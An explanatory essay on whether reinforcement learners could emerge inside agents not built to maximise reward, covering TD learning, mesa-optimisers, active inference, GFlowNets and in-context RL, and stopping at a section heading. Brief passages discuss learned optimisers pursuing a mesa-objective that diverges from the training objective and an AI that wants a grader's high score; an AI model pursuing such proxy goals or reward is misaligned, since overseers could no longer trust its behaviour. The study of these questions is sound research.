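# Reinforcement learners inside agents that do not maximise reward

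## The conjecture and the ideas it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning which actions to take from a numerical reward signal. The term refers both to tasks in which an agent must maximise its total reward and to the algorithms that solve them. Engineers use these algorithms to train game-playing programs, robots and language models, while psychologists and neuroscientists use them to model how animals and people learn. Some theories of agency start from something other than reward. One is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed. It describes an agent that acts to bring about the observations its own model treats as expected or preferred, and its supporters offer it both as an account of brains and as a way to build machines.

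People often behave as RL would predict. For example, they go back to a restaurant that served them well and drop one that didn't. If people are fundamentally active inference agents, this behaviour needs explaining. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about intelligence and aligning AI with human intentions, has suggested that this happens because an agent that does not itself maximise reward may have a reinforcement learner inside it.

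### Leventov's footnote

Leventov made the suggestion in two sentences of a footnote to a comment on the online forum LessWrong. The comment replied to "AGIs may value intrinsic rewards more than extrinsic ones", a post by a user writing as catubc. The archive of GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end to the forum, lists the post under 17 November 2022. Drawing on the psychology of motivation, catubc had argued that people do not simply maximise external reward. Rats learn the layout of a maze with no food in it, and people play and read for no evident gain. catubc asked whether anyone could design an AI that maximises no utility and minimises no cost.

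Leventov answered yes and named four designs. Besides active inference he listed ReduNet, a neural network built on a principle related to information gain; GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a score, where an ordinary maximiser would look for the top scorer; and an architecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which an agent plans with a model of the world and a built-in cost. On Leventov's account all four minimise only "some form of energy", which he took to be more than a new name for utility. (The built-in cost in LeCun's design already makes the list debatable.)

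In a footnote, he wrote that agents could still emerge inside these kinds of systems, and that "these embedded agents might in principle be RL". Perhaps this is why humans sometimes act like reinforcement learners although they are "fundamentally" closer to active inference agents.

The footnote makes two claims. The first is that certain architectures could contain inner reinforcement learners. The second is that such learners explain RL-like behaviour in people, which would be false if that behaviour had some other source, even if inner reinforcement learners were common in machines. Leventov gave no mechanism and cited no experiment for either claim, and his wording ("might in principle", "perhaps") is appropriately tentative.

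Leventov's other comments make the conjecture harder to interpret. He wrote in reply to a different post that humans are not RL agents at any level, since neurons and synapses do not represent a policy and human cognition does not have the RL form either. But he also expected that sufficiently intelligent RL agents, trained in rich enough environments, would probably come to behave like active inference agents. If each kind of agent can come to look like the other, an observer who sees only behaviour will have trouble telling which is the outer system and which is the inner one. In the exchange with catubc, Leventov also called both frameworks unfalsifiable, since each prescribes what an agent is. The word "fundamentally" therefore adds little to the conjecture until someone specifies what inside a person or a machine would count as either kind of agent.

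### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

A rat in a maze with cheese at one end illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the rat's situation, in this case its position. An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. The *reward* is a number the rat receives after each step, 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the rat can expect from there, and the value of an action is the total it can expect after taking that action in a given state. Usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so cheese ten steps away is worth less than cheese one step away.

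Rewards come from outside the learner, but it has to estimate values for itself. It could wait until each run through the maze is over, add up what it received, and correct its estimates then. Temporal difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single step the learner compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the state it has just reached. The gap between the two is the TD error. In the notation of *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on RL,

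δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s the state the learner has left and s′ the state it has entered. The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way along that gap:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the rat's estimate for a certain corridor is 0.5. It walks to the next junction, which it values at 0.8, and finds no cheese, so the reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the junction contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the TD error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's value rises by 0.022, to 0.522. The estimate rises even though the rat received no reward, because the corridor led somewhere better than the rat had estimated. If the rat makes the same walk again and the junction's value is unchanged, the error is 0.198 and the estimate becomes 0.5418. Further repetitions would move it towards 0.72,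 where the error is zero. Updates like these spread the value of the cheese backwards through the maze, one junction at a time.

A rat that goes by stored values alone is *model-free*. A *model-based* rat uses a model of the world to work out consequences. It knows that the left passage leads to the cheese and can change its plan as soon as it learns that the passage is blocked. Model-based agents may still keep values. The type of agent that Steven Byrnes describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* learns to predict its own immediate rewards and its longer-term reward expectations alongside everything else it predicts. Some RL algorithms keep no values at all. Policy gradient methods, in their plainest form, directly raise the probability of actions that preceded high reward.

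### Learned optimisers

Nothing so far explains how a reinforcement learner could arise in a system that nobody designed as one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the usual vocabulary for this. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because the person who designed it did the optimising.

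Training a neural network is optimisation in this sense because an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, searches possible settings of the network's weights for those that score well on the training objective. The search may sometimes find a network that itself runs an optimisation process, because doing so helps with the task. Such a network is a learned optimiser, or *mesa-optimiser*, a term coined in the paper from a Greek word for "below" as the opposite of "meta".

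The training algorithm selects networks by the base objective, which in RL is normally expected total reward. The learned optimiser selects its outputs by its own objective, the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote down. Training guarantees only that pursuing the mesa-objective scored well during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour there. If someone paints the doors blue and scatters red objects around the maze, an agent that learned the second objective will competently navigate past the doors to the red objects.

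The paper also defines a *behavioural objective*, which is what a system appears to optimise, judging by what it does. Any object has one if trivial objectives count; the bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap. Saying that people show RL-like behaviour, as Leventov does, therefore ascribes a behavioural objective to them but leaves open whether anything in their heads computes with rewards.

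A reinforcement learner inside a network would normally count as a learned optimiser, since Hubinger and colleagues class learning algorithms as optimisers. They mention early experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that carry information forward from step to step) acquired such algorithms in training. The definition does not require the inner objective to be reward. A learned optimiser might plan how to reach red objects without learning anything from reward.

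The paper also uses human beings as an example. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success but produced brains that optimise for other things, as people show when they decide not to have children. The paper offers this only as an evocative analogy, in which the learned optimiser is the whole brain. Leventov's conjecture adds another level beneath it, a reinforcement learner inside a brain that works mainly by active inference.

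### Two meanings of "embedded"

Leventov's phrase "embedded agents" can be confused with an earlier use of the term in the same community. In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant use it for agents that are part of the world they act on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who plays real life. Alexei sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside her environment, smaller than it, and made of the same material as everything else in it. Much of the theory of rational choice, including RL theory, was built for agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want a theory that would fit agents like Emmy.

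Leventov uses "embedded agent" to mean an agent inside another agent. A textbook example is a program that monitors the charge of a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's main controller. The program can be a complete goal-seeking agent whose environment is the rest of the robot and the robot's surroundings. Its position is closer to Alexei's than to Emmy's, since it has a clear input (the charge level) and a clear output (the commands). So an agent can be embedded in another agent and face almost none of the puzzles that interest Demski and Garrabrant, while a human being faces all of them whether or not any part of the brain is an agent.

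The two meanings overlap in one respect. Emmy consists of parts, and some of them might be agents, which Demski and Garrabrant count among her problems. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a subagent to make money, and the subagent may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such subagents can also arise by accident whenever someone searches a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents.

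Hubinger and colleagues (Garrabrant among them) warn against equating these accidental subagents with learned optimisers. A learned optimiser, they write, is a neural network that implements an optimisation process, not a subagent that has emerged within the network. When a reader said they could not see the difference, one of the paper's authors gave two reasons for the distinction. First, "sub" describes the wrong relationship, because the learned optimiser is the entire trained model, which is a product of gradient descent and not a component of it. Second, people who hear "emergent subagent" tend to imagine part of the model turning into an agent. This author thought that very unlikely, since it is unclear why a network with such a part would do better in training. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if a system develops in something like an evolutionary landscape, several routes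 could lead to subagents.

This distinction affects what Leventov's conjecture predicts. In the whole-network version, a system trained on an active inference objective ends up running an RL algorithm as a whole, so all its behaviour should look like RL. In the part version, the system continues to do active inference while one component runs RL and sometimes controls what the system does. Leventov wrote of agents emerging *inside* agents and of humans who *sometimes* act like reinforcement learners, which fits the part version. The author's objection applies to this version, so a defender of the conjecture has to explain what a system would gain from having such a component.

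Anyone defending the conjecture also has to say where the component's reward would come from. For the battery monitor, the charge level is an obvious candidate. GFlowNets already have a score that might serve as the reward. An active inference agent has preferences over observations but no separate reward channel, so some quantity inside it would have to serve as the reward, and the footnote does not specify one.

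Leventov's standard for how much structure a component needs to be an agent differs from the standard that Hubinger and colleagues apply to optimisers. In *All of Roman Leventov's Comments + Replies*, Leventov describes agency as something a physical system has from an observer's perspective. It depends on whether the observer predicts the system by assuming that it acts on a model of its own. Abram Demski replied that having a model means systematically correcting it from experience, and that the machinery of correction can extend well beyond the thing that holds the model, as a student's knowledge depends on notebooks and teachers. By Leventov's standard, a part of the brain is an embedded agent if treating it as one helps to predict it. Hubinger and colleagues would ask what algorithm it runs, which is easier to settle by looking inside.

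### Three readings of "behaves like a reinforcement learner"

The phrase at the centre of the conjecture has at least three meanings. On the *algorithm reading*, the system runs an RL algorithm internally: rewards change something in it, which alters its later actions. On the *value reading*, something in the system represents value or TD error. On the *goal reading*, the system pursues reward, meaning that it chooses actions because of its beliefs about what will be rewarded or scored well. An ordinary program that learns by TD updates and picks the action with the highest value satisfies both the algorithm reading and the value reading, which is probably why people treat them as the same. But even in quite simple cases, a system can satisfy one without the other.

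Suppose a program plays a slot machine with two levers. It stores one number, the probability of pulling the left lever, which starts at 0.5. Whenever a pull pays out, the program moves the probability of that pull a tenth of the way towards 1, so one payout on the left raises the stored number to 0.55 and a second raises it to 0.595. When a pull pays nothing, the number stays the same. This is a crude form of reinforcement learning, but the stored number does not estimate what a lever is worth. If both levers always paid the same amount, the program would still end up pulling one of them nearly every time. It also has no beliefs about payouts to guide its choice. Payouts shape what the program does, but it does not aim at them, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that the same may be true of far more capable systems.

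Sutton and Barto's chapter illustrates value without the rest through a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. Leaving the office, the driver expects a journey of 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects 35 more. The "reward" is elapsed time, with no discounting, so the TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. After 15 minutes on the motorway, the driver expects 15 more, and the error is 15 + 15 − 35 = −5. A slow truck then produces an error of +5. The driver computes values and TD errors throughout but takes the same road regardless. Nobody in the example wants more of the "reward"; *Temporal-Difference Learning* notes that if the aim were a short journey, the rewards would have to be the *negative* of the elapsed times. TD learning began as a forecasting method, and *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton,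 1988) presented it as a class of procedures "specialized for prediction". Although it belongs to the family of RL algorithms, the driver does not use it to learn which actions to take. Value can also be represented without any learning, as in a printed table of expected journey times that never changes.

Suppose a visitor who has never gambled reads on a notice that the left of the two levers pays today. The visitor wants the money and pulls left. The visitor is pursuing reward, though no past reward has trained the choice. It is less clear whether the choice involves no representation of value. Believing that the left lever pays is not the same as estimating total future reward, but anyone who had to weigh several uncertain payouts would soon need something like that estimate. The separation between pursuing reward and representing value is therefore the weakest of the separations, and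 a capable reward-seeker probably represents value somewhere.

The same separation matters for language models, whose weights usually stay fixed while people use them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* distinguishes an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score from one that wants training to reinforce the behaviour, which would require changing the weights. Either AI would fit the goal reading. The first could still want a high score long after training had ended, with no RL algorithm running in it.

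Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell these cases apart, and it may not be enough to distinguish any of them from inference. Suppose one player estimates the left lever's chance of paying by Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This player's estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one payout. Suppose another player uses only an error-correcting rule, with a starting value of 1/2 and a learning rate of 1/3. After one payout worth 1, the new value is 1/2 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2), which is also 2/3. For the two estimates to stay equal, the second player's learning rate has to fall with each pull, to 1/4, then 1/5 and so on. If it stays at 1/3, the estimates diverge, and an experimenter can tell the players apart given enough trials, but not from a single return to a lucky lever or a good restaurant.

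Theory bears on whether to expect any of the three readings to hold. Records of people's choices and experiments on networks with fixed weights bear mainly on the algorithm reading. Brain recordings and inspection of networks bear mainly on the value reading. Tests that offer a language model a reward for something other than what its user wants bear mainly on the goal reading.

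## How far active inference and similar designs differ from reward maximisation

Leventov's conjecture puts a reinforcement learner inside an agent of another kind, so it matters how much the outer agent differs from a reinforcement learner. Researchers have compared active inference agents with reinforcement learners in the actions they choose and the quantities they compute.

### From a model of the world to an action

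An active inference agent has a *generative model*, a set of probabilities describing how the world produces the agent's observations. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) sets out the version for discrete states and time steps. The world is in a hidden state s, and the agent receives an observation o. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability that each action will move the world from one state to another. For a rat in a dark maze, the state might be its position and the observation what its whiskers touch.

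The agent first works out which state the world is probably in, and this step involves no goals. Exact Bayesian updating is usually too slow, so the agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to reduce *variational free energy*. This equals the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), plus a measure of how far Q is from the correct Bayesian belief. The agent can't change what it has already observed, so it reduces free energy by moving its belief towards the correct one.

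Goals enter as a second probability distribution, C(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. Sajid and colleagues make each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so an outcome worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as probable. The agent then considers possible sequences of actions. For each sequence a, it predicts what would follow and computes the *expected free energy*:

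G(a) = D_KL[Q(o | a) ‖ C(o)] + E_Q(s | a)[H(P(o | s))]

The first term is the *risk*. Q(o | a) is the agent's prediction of outcomes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of Q × ln(Q/C). It is zero when predictions match preferences and positive otherwise. The second term is the *ambiguity*. H is entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable the observation would be even to someone who knew the state, and the agent averages it over the states it expects. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare aversion to ambiguity with a person looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where they can at least see whether the keys are there. The agent favours sequences with low G, takes a first action, observes the result and plans again.

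A little algebra turns the same quantity into

G(a) = −E[ln C(o)] − (expected information gain)

where information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the state. If ln C(o) is a reward plus a constant, minimising G means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for learning about the world. An agent with no preferences at all still has the bonus to pursue. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Their active inference agent went on seeking information, while an agent using Q-learning (a model-free RL algorithm) did not. A Bayesian RL agent also sought information, so curiosity without reward is not peculiar to active inference.

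### Two levers

Suppose a slot machine has one lever that wins every time and another that wins 80% of the time, and the player immediately sees the result of each pull. Ambiguity is then zero, so only risk matters. Let the preferences for a win and a loss be in the ratio exp(b) to 1, so b measures how strongly the player prefers winning.

At b = 2, the preferred distribution is 88.1% wins and 11.9% losses. The agent predicts 100% wins from the sure lever, so that lever's risk is ln(1/0.881) ≈ 0.127. The other lever's risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.881) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.119) ≈ 0.027. The agent takes the lever that wins less often because an 80% win rate has a smaller divergence from the preferred 88.1% than a 100% win rate does.

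| Strength of preference, b | Preferred share of wins | Risk of the sure lever | Risk of the 80% lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.013 | 80% lever |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.027 | 80% lever |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.148 | sure lever |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.506 | sure lever |

The agent switches to the sure lever at b ≈ 2.5. Choosing the 80% lever lowers expected preference by 0.2b but adds 0.500 of entropy, the unpredictability of the lever's outcome, so the sure lever is better once 0.2b exceeds 0.500. An ordinary reward maximiser would take the sure lever at any positive b, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which lever has the highest expected reward. Sajid and colleagues similarly describe a reward maximiser as trying to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent tries to spend time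 in states in proportion to its preferences.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes the machine. In the version above, winning and losing are states that the agent sees directly. The modeller could instead treat the lever pulled as the state and the win or loss as an observation that the state produces with some probability. The 80% lever then has an ambiguity of 0.500, which brings its expected free energy at b = 2 to 0.527, compared with 0.127 for the sure lever. Now the agent takes the sure lever at every positive b. The levers and preferences are the same as before, so we can't predict how an active inference agent will gamble without also knowing its model.

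### Sharp preferences and long plans

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved a general result about sharpening preferences. They made the preference for each state proportional to exp(βR), where R is the state's reward, and let β go to infinity, which leaves only the most rewarding states with any preference. They assumed finite numbers of states, actions and time steps, and an agent that knows the reward function and the probability of each outcome of its actions. They also assumed that an agent that cannot observe the state infers it exactly. They asked when the agent is *Bellman-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would earn more expected reward from any state at any time.

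How far active inference differs from reward maximisation depends on how the agent plans. In the standard scheme, the agent weights each complete sequence of actions by exp(−G), adds up the weights of the sequences that start with the same action, and picks the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this is Bellman-optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further ahead. An optimal planner works backwards, finding the best final action for every state it might be in, then the best action before that, assuming it will act well afterwards. The standard scheme scores fixed sequences, including ones that the agent would abandon once it saw which state it had reached.

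A two-step problem shows how evaluating fixed sequences of actions can lead to a worse choice. One corridor leads with equal probability to a red room or a blue room. The left door gives a reward of 1 in the red room, the right door gives 1 in the blue room, and the wrong door gives nothing. A second corridor leads to a certain reward of 0.6. An agent that plans to choose a door after seeing the room's colour expects 1 from the first corridor. But the fixed sequences "first corridor, then left" and "first corridor, then right" each succeed only half the time, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. With sharp preferences, the standard scheme therefore chooses the second corridor.

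A later recursive scheme, *sophisticated inference*, removes the problem by scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will go on to minimise expected free energy in whatever state it reaches. As β grows, this becomes the backward procedure, so the agent is Bellman-optimal over any finite number of steps. If several plans earn the same reward, the agent chooses one that leaves future states as open as possible.

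The limit is a severe condition, since it removes what made the lever player behave differently. The theorem also assumes the agent already knows how the world works and what the rewards are, so it doesn't cover learning. Still, active inference resembles reward maximisation outside the theorem too. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that choosing a preference distribution effectively means designing a reward function, and that engineers who scale active inference up commonly feed the reward from an RL environment to the agent as one of its observations. An inner learner in those systems could clearly get its reward from that observation.

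### Planning over beliefs

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares the two kinds of agent without taking preferences to the limit. It treats the agent's belief about the world as the agent's state, a standard way to handle worlds an agent cannot fully see. Both agents then face a decision problem over beliefs, with two differences.

An optimal reward maximiser takes into account that future observations will change its beliefs. It gives up immediate reward for information whenever the information should lead to better choices, so it needs no separate curiosity. An active inference agent using the standard scheme predicts its future beliefs as if it would never observe anything again. But its reward includes the information bonus, which Wei argues partly compensates for this omission. He derives an upper limit on how much reward the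 agent can lose compared with the optimal one, and this limit is lower than the limit for a planner with the same omission and no bonus.

The theorem lowers the ceiling on losses, which doesn't prove that the losses themselves are lower. Wei also assumes that every step yields an information gain of at least 2 in natural-log units, roughly what someone learns by finding out which of seven or eight equally likely possibilities is true. Pulling a lever that can only win or lose yields at most ln 2, about 0.69, so the theorem does not cover the slot machine.

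His account of how preferences trade off against curiosity doesn't need that assumption. If preferences are proportional to exp(λR), the agent in effect maximises R plus 1/λ times the information gain. It pursues reward alone when λ is large, but information may distract it from the task when λ is small. Sophisticated inference makes this distraction more likely in one respect. The agent already foresees how information will help it, so adding the information-gain bonus may lead it to gather more information than the reward justifies.

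### A reward that changes with the policy

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) examines what an active inference agent would have to compute, rather than which actions it would choose. In ordinary RL, the expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of the probability of being in each state times the reward there. Expected free energy adds the entropy of those probabilities, which makes the objective a nonlinear function of them. The value of visiting a state then depends on how often the agent already goes there, so no state has a fixed value.

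The slope of the objective, however, behaves much like a value. Under any given policy, Milosevic and colleagues assign each state a local reward, which is the log of its preference minus the log of the probability that the policy reaches it (minus a constant). Suppose the slot machine player at b = 2 may mix the two levers and currently wins 80% of the time. A win has a local reward of 2 − ln 0.8 ≈ 2.22 and a loss has one of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so the player should win more often. If the player wins 95% of the time, a loss is worth more (3.00) than a win (2.05) because losses are now rare. The two are equal at 88.1% wins, which the player reaches by pulling the sure lever about 40% of the time. A player who knew the odds and only wanted to win would never gain by mixing the levers.

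The algorithm that Milosevic and colleagues propose works in rounds. It computes how often the current policy would reach each state, and from that the local rewards. It then works backwards from the last time step, as RL planners do, to find how much local reward each action leads to in total, and shifts the policy towards the better actions, with a penalty for large shifts. The next round starts with new local rewards. Along the way an error appears,

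δ = r + U(next) − U(present)

where U is the local reward still to come. Apart from the missing discount factor, this has the form of the TD error. The team proved that the rounds converge on the lowest expected free energy as long as the model of the world stays fixed.

They also tested their agent on small grids. On a 5 × 5 grid with a preferred corner, it spread its visits widely, while an RL agent took the direct path. On a 10 × 10 grid with no preferences among observations, it was quicker than other active inference planners to learn how the grid worked. Reward-only RL learned almost nothing there, as expected in a task without rewards.

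This gives the conjecture a candidate for the inner learner's reward, built from the agent's own preferences and habits of movement. It also suggests that such a learner might give a system an efficient way to minimise expected free energy. But Milosevic and colleagues designed the algorithm by hand, so their work leaves open whether training would ever produce it or whether a brain uses anything like it.

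### GFlowNets and LeCun's architecture

A GFlowNet builds objects piece by piece, such as a molecule out of fragments, and is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. Its behaviour resembles the lever player's. If a win scored exp(2) and a loss scored 1, its target would be to win 88.1% of the time.

*Entropy-regularised RL* has nearly the same effect as a GFlowNet. It adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for the unpredictability of the agent's choices. When each step has only one possible result, the best policy takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. So if each object can be built in only one way, a final reward equal to the logarithm of the object's score gives exactly the GFlowNet's distribution.

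Usually an agent can build the same object in several ways. Suppose it makes a pair by adding two pieces, each A or B, and order doesn't matter. There are four routes (AA, AB, BA, BB) but three objects, since AB and BA make the same pair. If all objects score 1, the agent produces the mixed pair half the time, though it should do so a third of the time. The correction is to adjust the reward so that the routes to an object share its score. Adding ln(1/2) to the reward for each mixed route gives the four routes weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so each object comes out a third of the time.

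Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues proved in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) that an adjustment of this kind works in general. Deleu and colleagues also proved, in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024), that some of the usual training objectives for GFlowNets are equivalent to established algorithms for entropy-regularised RL. The "flow" in a GFlowNet is the total weight of the routes passing through a partly built object. The logarithm of the flow is that object's value under the adjusted reward, so a GFlowNet that estimates flows also represents value.

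LeCun's architecture, from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is closer still to ordinary reward maximisation. The agent adjusts an imagined sequence of actions to lower the cost that its world model predicts. Part of that cost is hard-wired and resembles pain or hunger. Another part comes from a critic, which is trained on the agent's memory of past states to predict the hard-wired cost that will follow from each. With the signs reversed, the hard-wired cost is a reward and the critic is a value function, which LeCun included by design rather than leaving it to emerge.

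(ReduNet, the fourth design on Leventov's list, learns to represent and classify data. It doesn't choose actions, so the comparison hardly arises.)

### The dispute over the free energy principle

Active inference grew out of the *free energy principle*, Friston's proposal that anything that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising variational free energy. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors, an idea he considers much older than the principle, but he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. He argues that because it is a tautology, as even its supporters say, it can imply nothing about any particular brain beyond what already follows from its assumptions. A tautology can still be useful, but Byrnes had yet to see "any concrete algorithmic claim about the brain"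 that wasn't easier to discuss without the principle.

Byrnes gives the example of a thermostat. In the language of active inference, it "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. But it is much easier to work out what happens when its spring sticks, or when two thermostats control one heater, by thinking of a thermostat as a feedback controller. Likewise, if a lizard's brain runs an RL algorithm that rewards warmth when the animal is cold, Byrnes would describe it as an RL algorithm with that reward.

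He also argues that changing a prediction to fit the world and changing the world to fit a prediction are different learning problems, though they may share an equation. After a wrong prediction, the brain can observe what the right one would have been, but after a bad action it can't observe what the right action would have been and has to find out by something like RL. If he is right, a brain that does active inference needs a component that learns from reward or something like it.

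Leventov responded in March 2023 with *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He accepted that perception and action almost always have separate implementations, but thought the system they form together was also worth studying. He offered DishBrain as an algorithmic success. In that experiment, Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of *Pong*, designed the feedback using ideas from active inference, and reported apparent learning within five minutes. A commenter thought the cultures had done only very slightly better than the controls. The commenter also said that even if the result was real, Byrnes could say that the neurons had some property that implements RL, and an outsider couldn't decide between the two explanations.

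Leventov answered that neither description of the lizard is the normal one until someone finds out which algorithm predicts the animal better. He also conceded that he found the usual step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, and preferred to treat active inference as a theory of agency merely inspired by the principle. The philosopher Daniel Williams (2021) had criticised a similar step. He argued that the principle is sometimes a way to redescribe the fact that self-organising systems exist and sometimes a claim about how they keep themselves in existence, and that its supposed consequences for brain mechanisms depend on confusing the two. A harsher preprint, *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, argues that the principle offers no mechanisms at all and relabels ordinary feedback control.

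These criticisms apply more strongly to the principle than to the planning scheme. Given a fixed model and a preference strength of 2, the scheme predicts that the lever player will take the worse-paying lever, and an experiment could disprove this. In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, and the reverse, which he thinks active inference cannot accommodate. The planning formula can, because it keeps predictions (Q) separate from preferences (C). But the distribution C then works as the agent's goal, and the exponential formula makes it equivalent to a reward function.

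### Behaviour and mechanism

An active inference agent behaves differently from a reward maximiser only when its preferences among outcomes are mild compared with what it could gain in variety or information, or when it plans several steps ahead with the standard scheme. GFlowNets are designed not to maximise their raw score. LeCun's agent differs from a reward maximiser mainly in the sign of the quantity it optimises.

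"Reward" here has to mean a particular reward specified in advance, such as the machine's payouts. If any reward function will do, saying that an agent does or does not maximise reward tells us almost nothing. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that any RL agent meeting their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. One of those assumptions is that the agent responds to its environment without randomness, and Wei notes that a related condition remains unconfirmed in real environments. Even where the equivalence holds, a theorist who can pick the model and preferences after the fact can describe the same choices as active inference or as reward maximisation.

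Knowing that an agent uses active inference reveals very little about its mechanism, because many algorithms can minimise expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that existing methods typically use tree search or dynamic programming, although the free energy principle would suggest that plans should come from inference itself. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes active inference as working without explicit rewards or value functions, but cites work by Malekzadeh and Plataniotis that trains active inference agents with an actor (a policy) and a critic (a value estimate). Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues regard every active inference agent as model-based, yet *Distributional Active Inference* aims at a model-free version. An active inference agent may therefore satisfy the value reading, or even the algorithm reading,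 because of how an engineer built it.

This weakens the second half of Leventov's conjecture, that inner reinforcement learners explain why people sometimes act like reinforcement learners. A person who was an active inference agent with sharp preferences would go back to the good restaurant even without an inner learner. Leventov comes close to accepting this in his reply to Byrnes. He writes that when actions and observations involve no random noise, active inference becomes entropy-regularised RL exactly, so treating a lizard or a human being as that kind of RL agent doesn't contradict active inference. An inner learner helps explain people's behaviour only if they make choices that a planner with their model and preferences would not make, or if researchers find such a learner in the brain.

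## Why a system trained to predict might contain a reinforcement learning algorithm

Leventov's footnote doesn't explain why training would produce a reinforcement learner inside a system that nobody trained to maximise reward. One explanation is that the agent may not know which task it faces. The best action then depends on what has happened so far, so a network that produces or predicts good actions has to extract the relevant facts from that history.

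### Levers with unknown odds

A player faces a slot machine with two levers. Each lever has a fixed chance of paying out, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the player knows neither. So far the player has pulled the left lever four times, with three wins and one loss, and has never tried the right one. Bayes' rule gives a lever's expected payoff as

(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

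which is 4/6 for the left lever and 1/2 for the right. With one pull remaining, the player should pull left. With enough pulls remaining, the right lever is worth a try, because it might pay nearly every time and the player could then stay with it.

Over many such machines, a player who always pulls left wins only half the time. To choose well, the player needs to know the number of wins and losses on each lever, not just the last result. After "win, win, win, loss" on the left lever, its expected payoff is 4/6, and a player with one pull remaining should stay with it. After "loss, loss, win, loss" it is 2/6, and the player should switch, although both records end in a loss.

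Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the next move in records of good players and then freezes its weights. The weights can't contain the counts for a machine the network has never encountered. To predict well, the network has to compute the counts, or something equivalent, in its *activations*, the numbers it produces while processing a record. It could instead keep a running value for each lever and correct it with a falling learning rate, which gives the same estimates as Bayes' rule. In both cases, payouts change the network's activations, which change its next output. If the engineer connects the predicted moves to a real machine, the network will play, and its play will improve with experience. It therefore satisfies the algorithm reading, although the engineer trained it only to predict.

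This argument has a gap because a cruder rule, such as predicting whichever lever has won more often lately, would get most moves right. Also, if the records come only from players who already know their machines, the network can predict each move from the previous moves without using the payouts.

That shortcut is much less useful when the records follow a learner from its first attempt. Consider the crude learner described earlier, whose only memory is its probability of pulling left. After two payouts on the left, the best prediction of its next move is "left, with probability 0.595", and the obvious way to compute such predictions for records of any length is to apply the learner's own update rule. Experiments on *algorithm distillation* do something similar with real RL algorithms. As described in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang,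 2025), researchers run an algorithm from its starting point until it stops improving, so rewards are low early in the record and high later. They then train a network to predict each action from everything before it. Because this trains the network to imitate an RL algorithm, it is unsurprising that the network behaves like one.

### Why training leaves the learning to the network

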